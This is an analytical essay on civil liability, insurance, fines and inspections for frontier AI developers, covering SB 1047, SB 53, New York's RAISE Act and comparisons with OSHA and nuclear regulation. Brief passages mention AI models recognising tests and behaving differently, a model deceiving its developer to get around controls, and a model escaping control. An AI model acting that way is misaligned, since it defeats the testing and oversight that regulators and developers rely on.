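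Geistfeld, the lead drafter of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect, because it could greatly increase the cost of insuring against injury (*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, 2026). This concern matters more for everyday injuries than for catastrophes, because most catastrophe victims would have no adequate insurance anyway.

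### Compulsory insurance

A law could require a company that can't pay for a catastrophe to buy insurance that covers the damage. The company would not buy it voluntarily. If the company with $5 billion insured against the full $400 billion, nearly 99 percent of its premium would cover losses it would not otherwise have to pay. Shavell proved that a company in this position will buy no liability insurance if it cares only about its average return.

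The law can require companies to insure fully against the harm, which gives the insurer a reason to care about safety. A fair premium would be $4 billion a year for the careless company (1 percent of $400 billion) and $2 billion for the careful one. A company worth $5 billion couldn't afford either for long. Shavell would see this as an advantage of the rule, because a company that can't pay for the risks it creates probably shouldn't create them.

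Insurers are unlikely to sell a $400 billion policy, but a much smaller one would be enough to change the decision. With $20 billion of cover, the precaution would cut the company's premium by $100 million, which is what the precaution costs. An insurance requirement can therefore improve a developer's behaviour even if it would leave most victims of a catastrophe uncompensated.

All of this assumes that the insurer can see how careful the company is. If it can't, every company pays the same premium however careful it is, and a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care. Shavell therefore found that compulsory cover can make things worse, and reached the same conclusion in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005). An insurer of AI companies could easily check whether a test had taken place, but would find it much harder to judge whether the test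 was any good. It might also have little past experience from which to set a price.

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, thinks policymakers could solve this with a carefully designed insurance requirement. He wants one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers, to cover a few large developers for only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. It could then afford to hire experts, inspect its members and set conditions. He would bar developers from meeting the requirement through a "captive", an insurer that the developer owns, because no outsider would then be checking. He considers a broad requirement that covered routine risks much worse. His employer has an interest in the growth of AI insurance, but his paper also describes insurers that helped their customers hide information or tick boxes to avoid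 liability.

Weil also wants compulsory insurance. A notice for his talk at Harvard College (2026) describes requirements that would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. That would suit the theory, because the gap between harm and assets also grows. But a regulator or an insurer would again need test results before the model causes harm, to measure those capabilities.

In January 2026, Weil and Reti's *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers) proposed catastrophe bonds, which already exist for hurricanes, as a way around the shortage of insurers. Investors put up money and receive high interest, but lose their money if the named disaster happens. The interest rate would in effect be a public estimate of how dangerous a developer was. Investors would have to agree on what event triggers the loss, which is easier for a hurricane's wind speed than for an AI system's part in a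 pandemic.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a different solution in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes* (2011). Under their two-tier system, a company must first show that it can pay damages up to a large sum. It then pays an annual tax equal to the expected harm above that sum. If the $5 billion developer had to cover the first $5 billion of harm itself, its tax would be about $3.95 billion a year without the precaution and half as much with it. It would take the precaution immediately. It might also stop developing such models, for the same reason as with full insurance. Every company that creates the risk would pay the tax before any harm occurs, whether or not it has broken a rule. The weakness of the tax is that officials would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and the tax would be wrong in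 proportion to their error.

Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed in Lawfare that the other frontier companies should share whatever damages one company could not pay. This would raise more money for victims and give companies a reason to watch each other. But the careless company would still lose no more than it owned. Shavell's condition for making third parties pay is that they can control the person who causes the harm, and competing companies can't inspect each other or give each other orders. The rule would need to give them some power to do so.

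Shavell mentions two simpler measures. A minimum asset requirement would exclude the poorest companies, including some that could easily have paid for their expected harm. Criminal punishment deters managers whose company has no assets left to lose, because they can still go to prison.

### The skipped test under liability alone

Suppose that no state agency could fine or sue the company in the hypothetical case, and that it could only be made to pay damages. The biological weapons test itself might be cheap, and most of the cost might come from a month's delay while rivals released their own models. If the delay cost $100 million and the test would have halved the risk, the earlier numbers apply. The company would skip the test if $5 billion were at stake, but it would probably run it if $300 billion were at stake and its managers believed in the danger and expected that victims could prove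 their case.

Its broken promise would help those victims in court. A company that had never promised the test would be legally safer, and one that had run it and ignored a bad result would be the most exposed. A developer worried mainly about lawsuits may therefore find it cheapest to make few promises and do little testing.

Punitive damages would not have changed the result unless the model first caused some smaller harm. Compulsory insurance might have changed it, because an insurer could have asked for the test result before agreeing to cover the release and could easily have noticed if the report was missing. The insurer could also have refused to pay if the company had broken the terms of its policy, but that would have left the victims with nothing unless the law made the insurer pay them anyway.

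The state would still have had to make sure that the company bought the insurance. An uninsured developer, like an uninsured driver, has not yet hurt anyone, so no victim will complain. A liability system strong enough to deter a small company therefore needs a penalty or an injunction that can be applied before harm occurs.

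## What other dangerous industries show about penalties before harm

The calculation for the $5 billion company assumes that managers compare expected costs and act on the result. Frontier AI laws are too new to show whether AI companies do this. But for decades American officials have inspected factories, fined polluters and billed companies for toxic spills, and economists have measured how the companies responded.

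### Inspecting workplaces

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit workplaces where something has just gone wrong. Inspections can look useless because these workplaces have high injury rates to begin with, or effective because their rates tend to fall back after a bad year whether or not anyone visits.

Between 1996 and 2006, Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have picked but did not. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no evidence that the inspected companies lost jobs,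 sales or creditworthiness, or closed more often. The estimates are imprecise, since the data were compatible with a fall in injuries of about 2 to 18 percent.

In testimony to a House subcommittee that June, Levine (2012) explained why the team had counted workers' compensation claims instead of using company injury logs. Inspectors often find gaps in the logs and make the company fill them, so an inspection can raise the number of recorded injuries while making the workplace safer. In the late 1980s, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) imposed multi-million dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Similarly, if a state fined an AI developer for hiding an incident, reported incidents might jump across the industry, and legislators could mistake better reporting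 for worse safety.

Levine described the study as a randomized controlled trial, but the Department of Labor's review rated the evidence "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its sample, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves. That group may have included companies that the agency had picked but never visited.

The same team later studied a federal programme that used a lottery to pick which of 13,251 workplaces with unusually high injury rates to inspect. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, being picked reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over four years. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a result at least that large about 7 times in 100, just above the usual cutoff of 5.

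*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports a higher published estimate, with each inspection leading to 9 percent fewer serious injuries over five years. The lower figure follows the analysis plan that the team fixed in advance, but it is probably too low, because OSHA never inspected a fifth of the workplaces it picked and later visited about a quarter of those it had not picked. Inspections probably do reduce serious injuries, though modestly. They are also cheap, since each one cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented between one and two and a half serious injuries.

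All these studies compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones. They could not measure how the threat of inspection affects the uninspected workplaces, as Levine acknowledged, and a law on frontier AI would depend mostly on that threat.

### What one fine does to other companies

The best-designed study of the threat of penalties, *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005), followed 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had a permit limiting its discharges of two common water pollutants, and each reported its own discharges every month. The mills broke their limits 423 times, but regulators issued only 24 fines for this, averaging $48,000.

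In the year after a mill was fined, the probability of a violation fell by about two thirds across the state. The fined mill improved little more than its neighbours, so most of the effect came from other mills learning that the regulator was willing to fine. The effect faded to about 27 percent in the second year.

A fall of two thirds for $48,000 is less striking given that violations were already rare. More than half of the mills never broke their limits, and the average regulator saw about two violations a year. The early fines may also have caused most of the fall by teaching mills that they could be fined at all. One more fine would presumably have less effect if the regulator already fined every violation.

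The evidence weakens two other explanations. One is that regulators issued fines after temporary bursts of violations that would have ended anyway. But such bursts died out within about three months, and a fine came more than five months after the violation on average. The other is that mills responded to fines by falsifying their reports. Shimshack and Ward found no significant difference in how mills reported when an inspector was present. False reporting was also a crime for which employees could go to jail.

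The paper-mill result shows what fines can do when regulators already receive honest reports, but it is much weaker evidence about fines when they do not. This is relevant to the perjury penalties that Anthropic wanted to remove from SB 1047.

The study is also relevant to the bill's final form, which relied mainly on injunctions where there was no harm. Shimshack and Ward separately examined formal orders and notices that carried no payment, and detected no effect on compliance. There were only 44 of them, so the study could have missed a small effect, and a judge's order backed by contempt of court is stronger than a letter from an agency. Still, the finding is consistent with the prediction that an order without a payment deters little.

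Publicity can also deter violations. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces that had broken safety rules, using a cutoff to decide which cases to announce. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used that cutoff to separate the effect of the announcement from the seriousness of the case. It found that one press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 additional inspections would have. Employers seem to have worried about how their own workers would react.

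That is encouraging for anyone who, like Anthropic in 2024, expects publicity to discipline AI developers, whose staff are scarce and have signed open letters. But an OSHA press release announces a violation that OSHA has found, whereas outsiders have to find violations themselves when a company publishes its own account of its safety work.

### What companies do when they might have to pay

The evidence on liability is older and harder to interpret. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers such as workplace exposure to carcinogens, where disease may appear decades later and the damages are then very large. The size of the damages gives a company a strong reason to avoid paying them, and the delay gives it time to hand the dangerous part of its production to a small company that will have little money left when the victims sue.

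Ringleb and Wiggins argued that changes in liability rules in the early 1970s encouraged companies to do that. They found that between 1967 and 1980, small firms' entry into hazardous American industries grew noticeably faster than the general trend. Similarly, *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, found that companies facing lawsuits over workers' exposure to hazardous materials were more likely to buy from outside suppliers instead of making things themselves, and that small firms took on more of the industry's production.

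Counts of new firms do not show why the firms were founded. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Hansmann and Kraakman pointed out that the 1990 study did not separate subsidiaries of large companies from independent businesses, which would have helped to show who was evading which liabilities. They still thought the evidence of evasion was strong, and gave more direct examples. Tobacco companies had put their businesses into separate subsidiaries and said publicly that they did so to limit their liability. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil.

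Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that lawsuits may be a poor way to control hazardous industries. Hansmann and Kraakman thought one could just as easily blame limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they have invested. They proposed making shareholders pay, in proportion to their holdings, any damages the company cannot pay. For the $5 billion developer, that would put the investors' other wealth at stake as well as the company's. It would be a much more drastic reform than anything in SB 1047.

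Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, tested whether liability made companies more careful. American states had adopted strict liability for cleaning up hazardous waste at different times, so the study compared the numbers of chemical spills that companies reported to the federal government. Strict liability made no detectable difference for halogenated solvents. For acids, ammonia and chlorine, small firms caused a disproportionate number of spills in states with strict liability, as one would expect if companies without much to lose were doing more of the dangerous work.

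The spill reports rarely identified the company responsible, so Alberini and Austin had to work with totals for each state. They also had to separate cause from effect, because a state with many spills has more reason to adopt a strict law. When they allowed for this in a later paper, *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Austin and Alberini, 2001), the result changed. They found that strict liability reduced both the frequency and the severity of releases, though the effect varied with the size of the firm, and small firms may have specialised in risky work. This conclusion deserves caution because it depends so heavily on the statistical method, but liability probably makes companies more careful on average and also shifts some of the danger to companies that cannot pay.

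### Nuclear power uses both

The accidents of most concern in AI policy are rare and enormous. Nuclear power has accidents of this kind, unlike paper mills and ordinary factories. The United States regulates nuclear power before harm occurs and also has special rules for compensating victims afterwards.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, can fine an owner for breaking any of its rules without waiting for an accident or going to court first. The maximum fine is $372,240 per violation per day, which the NRC (2026) left unchanged in June. The agency can also order a reactor to close. In 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty, although nobody had been hurt.

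Under this rule, the penalty for a continuing violation grows every day, up to about $136 million in a year. Nobody has to decide when the violation counts as a second one, which a court would have had to do under the early drafts of SB 1047.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets the rules for paying victims of nuclear accidents. Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, but they were reluctant to risk unlimited liability, so the Act limits what they can owe and, in exchange, ensures that some money will be available for victims. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, owners must buy $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. In January 2024, the figure rose from $450 million. According to the statute's text on OpenJurist, the requirement for large reactors is tied to the most that private insurers will sell.

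If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the other large reactors have to contribute too. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, puts the two layers together at about $16.1 billion per incident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that each owner pays the second layer in instalments of at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, or about $2.3 billion a year for all 95. Collecting the whole sum would take nearly seven years. Above the limit, victims would depend on Congress to approve more money, and the Act does not specify where it would come from.

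No American nuclear accident has led to claims larger than the first layer of insurance, so the coverage beyond it has never been needed. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and came to about $71 million, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Price-Anderson compensates better than it deters. A careless owner whose reactor melts down owes the same maximum contribution as a careful owner elsewhere. The careless owner also loses the reactor, which is a serious penalty, but that would happen without the Act. Sharing payments gives owners a reason to worry about each other's safety, but most of the pressure to take precautions has to come from the regulator. This is close to the mix of regulation and liability that Shavell recommended for harms a company cannot pay for, though the liability is weaker than he would want.

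One country with a few dozen owners and one serious meltdown is too little evidence to tell how much this system contributed to the industry's record, or which part of it worked. Reactor design, the owners' fear of losing an expensive plant, and luck may also have contributed.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Inspections and fines worked on workplaces and paper mills under fairly favourable conditions. The rules were settled, and inspectors could recognise a violation, such as a discharge above the permitted limit. Violations were also common enough for regulators to show that they would act.

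Whether AI meets the first condition in 2026 depends on what triggers the penalty. An official can check for a missing document or a skipped test almost as easily as for an illegal discharge, but there is no numerical limit on how dangerous a model may be. The factory evidence therefore supports penalties for missing documents and broken promises much better than penalties for inadequate plans. On this point it favours Anthropic's July 2024 list, which kept penalties for breaking a plan, over the final text of SB 1047, which mostly did not.

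Violations are also harder to recognise in AI than in a factory, partly because inspectors would need to be experts. Mills knew when an inspector was coming and could in theory have cleaned up for the visit. An AI model can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, so the result can be misleading even if the developer and the inspector are both honest.

With only a handful of frontier developers, a regulator will have few chances to establish a reputation. If a state let the first clear violation pass, all of them would learn that violations can go unpunished. But every developer would also hear about a fine within hours, and the deterrent effect that one mill's fine had on its neighbours might well be stronger in an industry this small. Since that effect faded within two years, the state would have to keep enforcing the law.

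A small industry is also easier to inspect. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) reports that OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of their workplaces a year, and that the federal study's researchers estimated better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries. A state could inspect every AI developer, though it would still have to choose which models and tests to examine.

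The frontier AI industry is too small for anyone ever to measure the results of inspections properly. The federal study followed more than 13,000 workplaces with many injuries each, and its main result still fell just short of the usual standard of proof. Data from five or six companies with no catastrophes could not show whether inspections prevent one, even after decades. Legislators who want such proof before they allow penalties will never get it, and neither will those who want proof that liability alone is enough.

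Liability works only when harms are frequent enough for companies to learn from and small enough for them to pay for. Everyday AI harms, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice or an agent damaging somebody's files, meet both conditions. Thefts and break-ins by AI agents probably do too, at least for the richest developers. A pandemic meets neither condition, and the closest comparison to it in the liability studies is the worker exposed to a carcinogen, whose employer had years to move its assets out of reach.

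A chemical company could hand a dirty process to a small contractor, but an AI company could not do the same with training a frontier model, because a small contractor could not afford it. The AI company could still use a subsidiary, or let a small firm adapt and sell the model and take the blame for what customers did with it. A law that covers only the most expensive training runs would miss adapting and selling models, the part of the business that is easiest to move to another firm.

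Nuclear power resembles frontier AI in the ways that matter most for liability, because both have few operators and a disaster could cost far more than any of them could pay. But a shared fund for AI would be split among fewer companies. If five developers had to match the second layer of nuclear cover, each would owe about $3 billion after a catastrophe, compared with around $165 million per reactor. The whole nuclear fund would still pay only 4 percent of the $400 billion catastrophe in the earlier example.

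The other difference is that engineers understand how reactors fail and have operated them for decades, so the NRC can write detailed rules. Nobody yet understands frontier models that well, and developers replace them within months. An AI regulator could therefore be given the NRC's powers, such as daily fines and shutdown orders, much sooner than it could write rules as detailed.

### The skipped test under nuclear rules

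Suppose the test in the hypothetical case had been a condition of a nuclear licence, and the owner had restarted a reactor without doing it. The NRC could fine the owner for each day of operation and order the reactor shut down until the test was done, without having to show that the reactor was dangerous. The fines could reach $20 million, SB 1047's maximum for a first violation, after 54 days. No version of SB 1047 clearly gave California both powers over a developer that had harmed nobody.

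The reactor's owner also could not drop the test the day before restarting, because changing a licence condition requires the NRC's approval. An AI developer that writes its own safety plan can remove a test it finds inconvenient. To prevent this, a law would have to name the test or let an official refuse the change, and that official would need to know whether the test was worth keeping.

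## September 2024 to early 2026: the veto, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, so California's courts never had to interpret it. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", and wrote that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He did not mention the attorney general, the penalties or the August amendments.

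Newsom objected that SB 1047 selected models by cost and computing power. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted a law based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

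Newsom's complaint that the bill ignored the setting in which a model is used makes more sense for software that screens job applicants than for catastrophes, since a model that mostly writes emails can still help someone make a pathogen. His complaint that the bill left out small models was more reasonable, but it was a reason to cover more models, not to veto the bill and leave none covered in California. The law he signed a year later still selects models by computing power and ignores the setting, so he evidently came to accept both.

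Wiener called the veto a missed opportunity. In a statement published by the California State Senate, he said he looked forward to working with the governor's experts "while we still have an opportunity to act before a catastrophe occurs".

### What the working group recommended

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers and industry leaders, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the resulting Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The group did not endorse any bill, but supporters of SB 53, Wiener's next attempt, quoted its recommendations at length in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written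 for the Assembly's vote.

The group's principle was "trust but verify". It wanted developers to disclose their models' risks, what they were doing about them, and the results of tests before release, including tests by outsiders. It also recommended incident reporting that would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, because this "maximally grows the evidence base". It wanted broader protection for whistleblowers, pointing out that an action can clearly pose a risk and violate a company's own policies without breaking any law. The skipped test was an example in 2025, when California had no statute specifically requiring a developer to follow its safety plan.

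These recommendations are about information, which suited a governor who had asked for evidence. If officials do not yet know which precautions work, collecting test results and incident reports is a sensible way to find out. But incident reports are most useful for learning about frequent accidents. For something as rare as an AI-assisted pandemic, the evidence would have to come mostly from tests and near misses, so how much officials learn depends heavily on whether companies run the tests and whether the law counts a near miss as an incident.

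### SB 53 and fines for broken promises

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, SB 53's version of the safety and security protocol. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

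Under section 22757.15 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), such a company can owe a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or send the state a compliant version of a document that the law requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
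- fails to comply with its own framework.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The state does not have to show harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 therefore allows earlier enforcement than the final text of SB 1047, whose main penalty did not apply to a company that broke its plan without hurting anyone. Harm may still affect the amount, because the penalty depends on the "severity of the violation", and a company would argue that a harmless violation was not severe.

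These penalties are much smaller than SB 1047's, whose cap for a first violation started at about $10 million for a newly trained model. SB 53's maximum penalty is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company subject to it. Modest fines changed the behaviour of paper mills, but reducing a mill's discharges probably cost much less than delaying a frontier model does.

SB 53 also leaves a gap below its revenue threshold. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents, publish basic information about their models and avoid false statements. But the penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones face no penalty under it for breaking these rules. They also don't have to have a framework. An AI startup can be worth billions of dollars before its revenue reaches $500 million, so SB 53 may miss the companies that have too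 little to lose for liability to deter them.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, objected that companies might face liability for what a model might enable "rather than what it has demonstrably done". The objection applies much better to SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk than to SB 53, which fines a company over its documents, statements and broken promises. The attorney general can prove most of these violations without showing what the model could do.

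### What SB 53 does not penalize

A framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. The Assembly analysis said that the bill did not prescribe any particular standards for these frameworks. Gluck's (2026) chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, likewise notes that neither state explicitly requires specific tests.

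Mowshowitz's joke protocol, a promise to laugh at safety, would now violate SB 53 because it leaves out the ten required subjects. But a company could cover all ten and still promise very little, for example by writing that its experts consider biological risks and order further tests when they think it appropriate. The attorney general would find it nearly impossible to prove that the company had broken that promise. SB 53 does not include SB 1047's proposed requirement that protocols be objective and detailed enough for outsiders to check, so a vague framework is the safest legal choice for a company.

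The company can also change its framework without anyone's approval, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore argue that it had validly dropped a test before release even though the framework on its website still included it. The state would answer that the company has to follow the published framework, and that leaving it up was misleading. The law would be clearer if changes took effect only on publication.

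Legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the law does not impose a general duty to take such care.

The attorney general also gets less information directly than under the version that reached the Assembly floor in early September 2025, which would have had developers report incidents to the attorney general. Under the final law, they report to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass reports on to other agencies. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require an injury, a death or a catastrophic harm that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is a poor definition for a law meant to gather evidence before a disaster, because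 a model that escaped its developer's control and only damaged computers would not normally count.

### Could a court order the missing test?

SB 53's safety chapter does not mention injunctions. Its whistleblower provisions do, but they protect employees from retaliation and would not require a company to test anything.

The Unfair Competition Law probably offers a way around this, because it lets the attorney general seek court orders as well as small penalties when a company breaks another statute. California used it in November 2026 to seek orders against OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). SB 53 also provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Only the attorney general may sue for its civil penalty, but that rule does not restrict other remedies.

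A company would reply that the same act has an injunction clause for whistleblowers and SB 1047 had one for safety violations, so legislators must have left it out here on purpose. The state has the better argument, because legislators who wanted the $1 million penalty to be the only remedy probably would not have preserved all the others. If a court agreed with the state, a judge could order a company to run a test that it had promised in its framework. The state could also use the Unfair Competition Law against smaller frontier developers.

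An order to improve a weak framework would be much harder to get, because the company would not have violated SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law also prohibits "unfair" practices, so the attorney general could try to show that releasing a model under such a framework was unfair in itself. That would reopen the dispute over how much safety work is enough, without SB 1047's list of factors to guide the judge.

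### Half of Anthropic's bargain

SB 53 is close to the list that Anthropic proposed in July 2024. It penalizes a company for having no plan, ignoring its plan or lying about it, but lets the company decide what the plan contains. It also penalizes companies for not reporting incidents, but gives them the 15 days that Anthropic had wanted. It drops the power to act on an imminent risk and keeps only a shorter reporting deadline for incidents that pose such a risk.

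SB 53 adopts the limits Anthropic sought on enforcement before harm but omits the liability provision Anthropic had offered to make up for them. Under that provision, a developer whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would have shared liability for it. SB 53 leaves existing negligence law in place, and victims could use a company's published framework as evidence, but the law does not direct courts to count a weak framework against the developer.

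Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, praising its use of disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It argued that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with competitors. SB 53 stops a large developer from abandoning disclosure, but it does much less to stop one from cutting back its safety work, which the company can do lawfully by revising its framework and explaining why.

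In its endorsement, Anthropic also suggested that developers give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators be able to update the rules as the technology advanced. It did not ask for liability. A year earlier it had worried that a state office with a vague mandate would get the standards wrong, so its support for flexible rules suggests it had become more comfortable with regulators. Or it may simply have trusted rules about disclosure more than rules about safety.

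### The RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it

In June 2025 New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores. It covered companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. Like SB 1047, it required companies to write a safety and security protocol describing in detail how they would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

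The version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required more than paperwork. A developer had to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and could not deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk" of that harm.

The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation of these duties and up to $30 million for a later one, and could also ask for an injunction or a declaration. None of these remedies required harm or imminent danger. SB 1047 had always attached that condition to some remedy, first to injunctions and then to the main fines, but New York's legislators left it out of both. The commentary *RTFB the RAISE Act* likewise noted that the state could act against a sufficiently inadequate safety plan before any critical harm occurred.

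The bar on deployment would have been harder to use than it looks. If someone else, such as a terrorist, caused the harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence", and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A company would have argued that a 1 percent chance of an attack does not make the attack probable. A judge might have read the phrase as meaning little more than foreseeable, but the state would have had to win that argument to stop a release on these grounds.

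The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. A court would have decided that question if the company fought the case. But the attorney general would have chosen whom to sue, and a company facing a $10 million claim and a possible ban on its main product might have settled before a judge ruled. The objection therefore has some force against the bar on deployment, but very little against a fine for breaking a published plan.

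### The governor's rewrite

Governor Kathy Hochul sought the later changes to the RAISE Act. New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators pass amendments soon afterwards. According to City & State New York (2025), Hochul opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported that her proposal dropped the ban on deploying dangerous models and capped fines at $1 million.

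In the compromise, legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Hochul had proposed to extend to 15 days, according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. They also secured a larger penalty for repeat offenders. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on the basis of this agreement, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

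Hochul's stated reason for the changes was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She also wanted New York and California to share a single benchmark while the federal government lagged behind. Technology companies had pushed for a milder law too. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger protections, and eWeek reports that industry groups seeking the changes had held fundraisers for Hochul. The trade association NetChoice had asked her to veto the bill outright, partly because it would add to a patchwork of state laws (*Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*).

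The complaint about specificity was fair. The bill did not define "appropriate safeguards" or "unreasonable risk", so a company could not have known in advance what would satisfy a court. But the amendments deleted these duties instead of making them more specific, even though they also created a state office with the power to write rules, which could have used it to specify what the safeguards had to include.

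The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026), introduced in January, penalizes the same four failures as SB 53. It cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original figures, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended penalty section does not provide for injunctions, although Gluck's chart lists them. The amended act preserves existing remedies, and New York's attorney general can already seek orders against businesses that break the law repeatedly or persistently, but it is less clear that one skipped test would be enough.

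The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original, stricter version was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, and she signed the amendments on the 98th day, so on a literal reading the original was in force for about a week.

### New York's office

The amended RAISE Act goes further than SB 53 in one respect, by setting up an office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Large frontier developers will pay for the office, as they would have helped pay for SB 1047's Frontier Model Division. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that identifies its owners and contacts. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. It must hold a hearing first but does not have to go to court.

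The daily fine resembles the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, but it is hundreds of times smaller and applies only to registration. A developer that files its statement but skips its safety tests doesn't owe the fine.

The office's power to make rules may matter more. It can consider further reporting and publication requirements, including making companies send it their frameworks. In September 2026, when the office got its first full-time employee, Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Requiring such safeguards would restore part of what her amendments removed. Developers would have a good argument that a kill switch rule needed new legislation, because the act authorises rules to implement its provisions, and none of those provisions requires a way to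 shut a model down.

On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). In California, the Department of Justice had told legislators that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year to enforce the early September version of SB 53. Either team would be small compared with a large AI company's legal department, but would have only a handful of companies to watch.

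### Illinois and Minnesota

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in early July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled largely on the California and New York laws. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and the maximum penalties match New York's. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

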